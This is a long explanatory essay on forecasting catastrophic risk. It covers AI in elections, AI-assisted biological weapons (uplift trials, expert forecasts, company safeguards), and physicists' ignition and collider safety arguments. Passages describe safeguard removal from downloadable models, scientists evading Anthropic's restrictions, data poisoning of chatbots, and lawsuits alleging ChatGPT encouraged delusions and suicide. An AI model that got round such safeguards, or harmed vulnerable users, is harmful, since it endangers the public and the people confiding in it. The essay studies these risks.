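Experiments show that AI can persuade people, but the participants have agreed to pay attention, and most voters have not. Forecasting AI's effect on an election therefore also requires an estimate of the share of targeted voters who will read a message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message changes the minds of 3% of the people who read it, but only 2% of the voters it targets read it. It would then change the minds of 6 in every 10,000 targeted voters.

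By the US midterm elections of November 2026, many campaigns had adopted AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) puts the equivalent figure for the 2024 campaign at $50,000, so the total rose about 2,700-fold. The project thinks its new total is almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. Better tracking might explain some of the increase, but surely not most of it.

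Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reports that most of these ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. One ad showed the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The early warnings had been about foreign agents and anonymous trolls. Unlike a troll, who has to attract an audience, a campaign can pay to reach one. The ads cost an average of about $620,000 each, and presumably most of that paid for showing them.

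Covert propaganda had also improved. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. It tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation. This closely matches what OpenAI feared in 2019. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, also tested popular chatbots, which consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

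AI may come to influence voters more through answers to their questions than through fakes they happen to see. In a survey that Xinhua cites, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Political groups now track what chatbots say about candidates and advise on how to change it. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research centre, has warned of attempts to plant false information in the data that chatbots draw on. The difficulty of getting voters' attention held back fake news, but it is a much smaller obstacle for chatbots because voters come to them with questions.

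People who feared this were therefore early about how widely AI would be used in campaigns, and wrong that it would do serious damage in 2024. Whether AI affected the results in 2026 is still open. The advertising figures predate the vote and measure spending, and a candidate who paid for an AI attack ad might otherwise have bought an ordinary one that worked just as well. Anyone who still holds the original fear should say which election it applies to and what evidence would count, because a failed forecast without a deadline can always be described as early.

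### Harms from other directions

Brundage and colleagues also predicted that chatbots would win people's trust through long conversations, and that criminals would use this ability to trick people into giving away information. By 2026, OpenAI faced lawsuits over a very different kind of harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight US states sued the company in October, after Florida had done so in June. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI presented it as safe when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups. It is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to a particular death.

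The early warnings mostly did not cover this kind of harm. Brundage and colleagues deliberately limited their report to people who use AI to attack others, and OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding GPT-2 were also about misuse. If the states are right, a product that responded badly to a vulnerable person was enough to cause the harm.

This harm would also have been hard to find in testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case, but a service with 500 million users would harm 5,000 people. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how well the chatbot could converse would need to know how many people would confide in it, and in what state of mind, to predict the harm.

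Hacking was much more prominent in the 2018 report. In one scenario, criminals use AI to find software flaws and hold hundreds of millions of devices to ransom. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought a striking advance in this ability in April 2026, three years after the period the report considered had ended. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. An error of seven months is small in a three-year forecast, but it matters a great deal to a company that needed that time to repair its software.

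Even then, the harm also depended on who had the capability. Anthropic restricted the model and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems. A criminal group could have done far more damage if it had obtained the same capability first, and no forecast of the model's test scores could have predicted who would obtain it first.

One way to assess a feared misuse of AI is to ask what the people who would attempt it lacked before AI arrived. Propagandists already had plenty of lies but lacked attention, which AI did little to provide. Hackers targeting well-defended computers lacked skilled labour, which AI can replace. On that reasoning, hacking deserved more concern in 2018 than election deepfakes did. But this method would not have helped anyone foresee the harms alleged against ChatGPT, because it covers only harms that someone sets out to cause.

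## AI and biological weapons: how the risk has been estimated

Someone who wanted to start an epidemic would need knowledge, laboratory skill, equipment and materials. AI can supply knowledge, and the main dispute is whether it can also make up for a lack of skill. Too few large biological attacks have occurred to calculate a base rate, so researchers have to estimate the risk indirectly. Some measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than with other tools, usually the internet. Others ask experts for a probability. AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before either method gives a firm answer.

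### Two studies from early 2024

The first well-known uplift studies tested planning on paper. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three played attackers and planned a biological attack, with each person working up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. RAND, which published the study, concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

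Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted 15 teams and warned against treating the result as conclusive. With so few plans to compare, one unusually capable team could shift a group's average more than the AI did. The models also refused some requests, so the study partly measured their safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, in a session of up to five hours. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

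Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. OpenAI acknowledged that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects, and that nobody had established how large an effect would be dangerous. The experts, unlike the students, used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain doesn't show that AI helps experts more.

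Together, the two studies were fairly good evidence that the models of 2023 did not greatly improve people's written plans. The studies could easily have missed a modest improvement, and neither required participants to do laboratory work.

### AI overtakes virologists on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

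Such scores soon became common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that a new model, Beam, scored 52%, against 21.1% for human experts, and only tied for third place among 13 models. The experts' score looks low partly because questions can have several correct options, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. Beam tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose developer lets people download its models, and anyone with a copy of a model can try to remove its safeguards.

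AI also helps novices answer such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices averaged 27.7% on the virology test with AI, above the expert score, and 5.1% with only the internet. Across all the trial's benchmarks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds.

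Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials closer to RAND's. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's result to better models. That probably explains most of it, but Anthropic had also removed the model's safeguards, so its participants did not face refusals.

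### Novices in the laboratory

A better plan is useful only to someone who can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, working on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

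Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

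Other results slightly favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably gave novices a small benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

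AI could outscore virologists on exam questions but did little to help novices in the lab. One reason is that the person who writes an exam question has already noticed that something has gone wrong, picked out the relevant details and used the right terms. A novice has to do all of this and then judge whether the model's answer makes sense. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

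Some skills are also hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants may also have used AI badly, since 40% of those who had it never showed it an image. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

A gain on one task can also almost disappear over a sequence of tasks. Suppose 55% of people succeed at growing cells and 12% of those (an invented figure) complete the other two core tasks, so 6.6% finish all three. If AI raises the success rate for growing cells to 69% and the 12% stays the same, 8.3% finish all three, or about one more person in a group of 77.

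The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who could ask better questions and spot more of the wrong answers. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, describes another gap in the evidence. AI agents that can operate specialised biology software may have abilities that testers miss when they examine the two separately.

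### From test results to a probability

None of these studies gives the chance of an epidemic. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported an attempt to estimate it. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change under various assumptions about AI. The median experts' answers included these:

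| Assumption | Probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts thought two kinds of safeguards would together remove about 90% of the added risk. AI companies would keep their leading models' weights private and stop users from tricking the models into answering dangerous questions, and governments would require companies that sell made-to-order genetic material to check their customers and orders. But DeepSeek's downloadable model scores far above virologists on the test, so the condition that leading models' weights stay private no longer seems to hold.

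Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio tested o3 in April 2025, it already matched them. These experts underestimated AI progress at least as much as the forecasters who predicted mathematics scores did.

A conditional forecast depends on what else forecasters imagine would be true if the condition were met, so the yearly risk has not necessarily been 1.5% since April 2025. A biologist who imagined AI beating virologists on a test may also have imagined it guiding novices through real experiments, which the models of 2025 mostly failed to do.

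A second survey supports this doubt. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial and to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They began work on the survey in August 2025 or later, months after o3 had matched the virologists, but the median estimate was again 0.3%. The respondents and the exact question were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Still, if the virology result justified a fivefold increase, the new estimate should have been at least somewhat higher.

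The respondents' estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Their predictions of the trial were too high, especially for people with AI:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
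| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they know this work best. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Experts had first expected AI to take much longer than it did to answer virologists' questions, and then expected it to help beginners much more than it did. Raising every forecast about AI would have corrected the first mistake but made the second one worse.

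After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That small a change is sensible, because the trial was weak and tested only one possible route to an outbreak. The estimate also covers laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents what they would conclude from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the respondents' median estimate would rise to 0.7%. But their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was only 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

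### Acting without a firm probability

AI companies must choose their safeguards while estimates still differ 200-fold. Several have therefore set capability thresholds, which are abilities that would require stronger safeguards if a model had them. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

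Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards, but in May 2025 it could not rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, needed them. It said it had "not yet determined" whether they were necessary but applied them anyway. The safeguards include software that monitors conversations and blocks a narrow range of dangerous content, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

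OpenAI had a similar rating system. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach its "high" level for biological risk. OpenAI raised its rating that year, which the AI Digest's forecasters had given only a 30% chance. The miss is hard to interpret because a rating depends on the company's caution as well as the model's abilities, so a forecaster could have predicted the test scores perfectly and still been wrong about the rating.

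One argument for acting before a risk is confirmed is that good evidence arrives late. The laboratory trial began in June 2025, a month after Anthropic's decision, and its results came out the following February. By then companies had released newer models, and the results still did not rule out a substantial effect. A company that waited for proof would be making decisions about old models. Acting early also gave Anthropic time to find faults in its safeguards before it was sure it needed them.

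The other argument is about the harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could enable half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus. If it could, the full set of safeguards would cut the yearly probability of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, by the experts' estimates. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, the safeguards would therefore save 10% × 0.85% × 100,000, or 85 lives a year on average. The true figure could be far higher, because an epidemic could kill millions. Unnecessary safeguards also do harm by sometimes blocking legitimate research, but a company can remove them later. No single company could achieve the whole benefit, because some safeguards depend on governments and competitors.

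This calculation depends on the 10% estimate, which the "cannot rule out" rule does not require. The rule applies equally to a 1% and a 60% chance of danger, so a company's use of its safeguards reveals very little about the size of the risk. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its staff debate how large the risk is and whether they can meaningfully estimate it.

A related criticism is that nothing could prove such a rule wrong. Doubt can come from bad tests as well as from dangerous models, so a company could apply safeguards for years because it had never measured the right thing. The absence of disaster would also be weak evidence. Ten years without a large human-caused epidemic would be 97% likely if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 86% likely if it were 1.5%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would end the decade only 53% confident in the lower one. Peppin,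 Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that confident answers require both a sound account of how AI could increase the risk and a robust way to test that account.

Defenders can reply that the rule is a policy, which people should judge by its benefits and drawbacks. A household can sensibly buy fire insurance without proving that the house will burn down. They can also point out that the claim behind the rule is testable, because a trial can measure whether a model helps novices. The rule doesn't always lead to the same answer, as Sonnet 3.7 shows. Anthropic also said it might remove Opus 4's protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

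These replies mostly answer the complaint that the rule is unfalsifiable, but they would be stronger if companies said in advance which results would lead them to relax their precautions. "Significantly help" has no number attached, so almost any result leaves room for argument. Parry and colleagues' respondents did better by committing to specific estimates for specific trial results. The complaint about the size of the risk has no good answer yet. A company can reasonably act without knowing the size, but it should not cite its own precautions as evidence that the danger is large.

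### What is known about real misuse

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes five biological cases, according to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Over 30 days, Anthropic also found about 35 separate research efforts that might be concerning.

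The people in the five cases were working scientists who had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research, but the company could not tell whether they intended harm. Research that makes a pathogen more dangerous can be part of developing a vaccine. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that one project was meant for a military research institute. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, went further than Anthropic and called the cases examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. The figure of 35 research efforts is likewise a count of suspicious activity, and nobody outside the company can say how many were attempts to make a weapon.

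The way researchers and companies have studied the risk doesn't fit these cases well. The laboratory trial tested novices, and Anthropic's 2025 threshold concerns people with a basic scientific education. Professional scientists already have much of the skill the novices lacked, so AI might save them months of work even if it could never guide a beginner through an experiment.

There is also some evidence about less skilled people. *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט*, a July 2026 report in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, describes users who asked chatbots how to make poisons and biological weapons and sometimes received accurate answers. The companies banned the accounts, but the authorities did not know what had happened. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America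 since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. That count covers violent plots of every kind, so it is much stronger evidence that extremists turn to chatbots for help than that they want biological weapons.

None of these sources describes a biological attack that AI made possible. But companies can monitor only their own users, and a developer has no record of what someone does with a downloaded model on a private computer.

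## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders: fears tested by calculation

Physicists have several times had to ask whether an experiment could destroy the world. Like the experts who estimated the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, they had no past cases to count, but they could calculate what would happen from laws that other experiments had tested. Their answers were reassuring and, as far as anyone can tell, correct. It was harder to decide how far to trust the calculations.

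### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion would heat the surrounding air enormously. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

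Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, did the first check. In an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalls finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Meanwhile, Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite. By the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

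The best-known calculation is LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after Trinity. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. The gain comes from pairs of nitrogen nuclei, which fuse and then break up into lighter fragments, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts. The fragments collide with their neighbours and heat them. But some of the heat passes to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and air is so transparent to X-rays that this energy escapes. The three physicists called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

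safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy release

The air cools and the reaction dies out as long as the factor stays above 1. The factor falls as the air gets hotter, which the three called the "only disquieting feature" of their result. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* gives their lowest value as about 1.6.

That value applies at a temperature of over 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Wiescher and Langanke say that a real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, and that nitrogen nuclei at that temperature rarely overcome their repulsion and fuse. The hot region would also have to be big enough to stop the fragments before they escaped. By the report's figures, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, which would take the complete fission of over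 1,000 tonnes of material, compared with about one kilogram at Trinity.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch and that every reaction releases the maximum energy. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion rate without being told why. They found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed, so the true margin was larger than 1.6.

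Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) notes that the three still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and that they recommended further work. Teller had written to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk was greater at Trinity than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts at Trinity. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood gave a fuller answer in 1979, calculating that an ocean could ignite only if it contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the real oceans do, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons in it. The largest bomb ever exploded was about 50 megatons.

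### The three-in-a-million figure

In a 1959 article for American Weekly, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the Manhattan Project if the chance of destroying the world had proved to be more than about three in a million. She added that the calculated figure was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Writers often cite three in a million as the scientists' estimate, but in Buck's article, where the number comes from, it was the most that Compton would accept.

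No known calculation supports the number. Kent points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of disaster and no result from which anyone could derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier explained it differently, saying that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

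Still, Compton may well have named three in a million as a risk he could tolerate. As far as Kent could find, Compton never tried to correct the article, although it made him look like someone who had gambled with humanity's future. But the figure is worthless as an estimate of the danger, and Horgan misquotes it as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

Bethe insisted in 1976 that atmospheric ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. He was right, but physicists can feel just as sure of a calculation that turns out to be wrong.

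### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers missed

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its Los Alamos designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had omitted the reactions of one of them, lithium-7, from their model. In the explosion, lithium-7 broke up and supplied much of the energy. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this as an example of a model that fails even though the theory behind it is sound. The designers understood the nuclear physics, worked in one of the most exact sciences and knew that a mistake could be deadly.

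Castle Bravo's yield was about two to four times the prediction. A twofold error in the wrong direction would have reduced LA-602's safety factor from 1.6 to 0.8. This comparison somewhat understates LA-602's reliability, because the Castle Bravo prediction was a best guess, which could be wrong in either direction, while the safety factor came from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But pessimistic assumptions about the known reactions would not have accounted for a reaction missing from the model.

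### Strangelets and the evidence from cosmic rays

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure readers of Scientific American. He wrote that black holes were not a credible danger, but added that the collider might produce particles called strangelets. Although he judged a strangelet disaster "not plausible", the media began asking whether RHIC was safe.

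Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains a third kind, strange quarks. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, which is positive, and absorb it. It could then capture electrons until it was negative again, attract another nucleus, and keep growing. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the whole Earth might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

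Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, collisions would have to be able to produce them, and they would have to be negatively charged. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely. For example, collisions at RHIC are so hot that making a strangelet in one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

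The reviewers also had evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has survived about five billion years of being struck by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They estimated that these rays had caused about 2 × 10²² collisions between iron nuclei at energies like RHIC's, about 100 billion times as many as the collisions RHIC would produce between gold nuclei in ten years.

This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it creates flies off at almost the speed of light and probably breaks up in the lunar soil. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be moving slowly enough to survive.

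Dar and colleagues tried to close the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would also produce slow strangelets, which would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually make those stars explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so Dar and colleagues concluded that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so its risk would be below two in a billion a year, or two in 100 million over ten years.

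Even this limit depends on assumptions. Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay in space before reaching a star. They still did not think RHIC was dangerous, because their main reasons for confidence were theoretical.

### How small is small enough?

Kent argued that a risk of two in 100 million is not negligible when the whole world is at stake. About six billion people were alive at the time, so the risk was equivalent to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The table applies his method to other limits on the risk over ten years.

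| Limit | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Kent's comparison with British radiation rules | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00006 |

The last row comes from British rules on nuclear waste, which were meant to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Kent scaled this limit to the world's population, counting only people already alive. Counting future generations as well would make the acceptable risk about ten million times smaller.

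Kent also found mistakes in how the physicists described their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their limit allows, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The first draft of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors removed such remarks after Kent complained, but he believed the government had approved the collider partly because of that draft.

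Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's study of the question, called it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population. A better reply to Kent is that these numbers are upper limits. The evidence is also consistent with no risk at all, as Kent stresses, so the table is not an estimate of how many people RHIC was likely to kill. Some officials suggested that a risk was acceptable if it was smaller than the risk of human extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent objected that people cannot avoid the asteroid risk, and that its existence does not justify adding a risk they could avoid.

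Kent seems right that a laboratory offering an upper limit on risk as its reason for going ahead should ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the true risk were that high. RHIC failed this test when judged only by the limits from Dar and colleagues, so the case for running it also had to rest on theory.

### Why survival is biased evidence

There is a further problem with arguing that cosmic disasters must be rare because the Earth has survived for over four billion years. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Suppose that disasters destroy 99 of every 100 planets on which people could evolve. Everyone would still live on a surviving planet and see a long, safe history, just as they would if disasters never happened. Under Bayesian updating, evidence that is equally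 likely either way should not change the probability that disasters are common.

One solution is to look at objects whose destruction people on Earth would have survived, such as distant stars. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, a feared collapse of empty space into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If such collapses were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years at any given place. They then assumed that colliders are at least 1,000 times less likely than nature to trigger one, which gave a limit of one in a trillion a year.

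Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) found an error in the first version of their paper. That version applied the argument to every kind of disaster, but some disasters, such as asteroid strikes, can only destroy a planet that already exists. If asteroids strike young and old planets equally often, a planet's formation date is not evidence of how often they strike. In the later version, Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay, and they thank Kent for spotting loopholes. Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000, because the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review support a factor of only ten, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion a year.

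### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The theoretical case changed too. Jaffe and colleagues had calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be at least 10²² times too weak to matter. But *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders could not make black holes. By 2001, physicists were suggesting that a more powerful machine might make tiny black holes. CERN was building such a machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva.

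Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed that process. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. Ord and colleagues describe their argument as a series of defences. Several theories imply that the black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, some would grow too slowly to harm the Earth within its natural lifetime. Any that grew faster would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes, yet astronomers see many such stars that are very old.

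CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that there was no basis for concern about black holes or strangelets. By then, data from the RHIC collider had strengthened the case against strangelets. The LHC and RHIC have since run for years without disaster, though this is weak evidence about a very small risk.

The LHC argument is much stronger than one that depends on Hawking radiation alone, but its defences are not fully independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three defences has a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a shared mistake about gravity makes all three fail, the overall chance is at least one in a thousand.

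### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

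P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

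The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A smaller figure in the report would barely lower the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same allowance for flaws, the risk would still be about one in a million.

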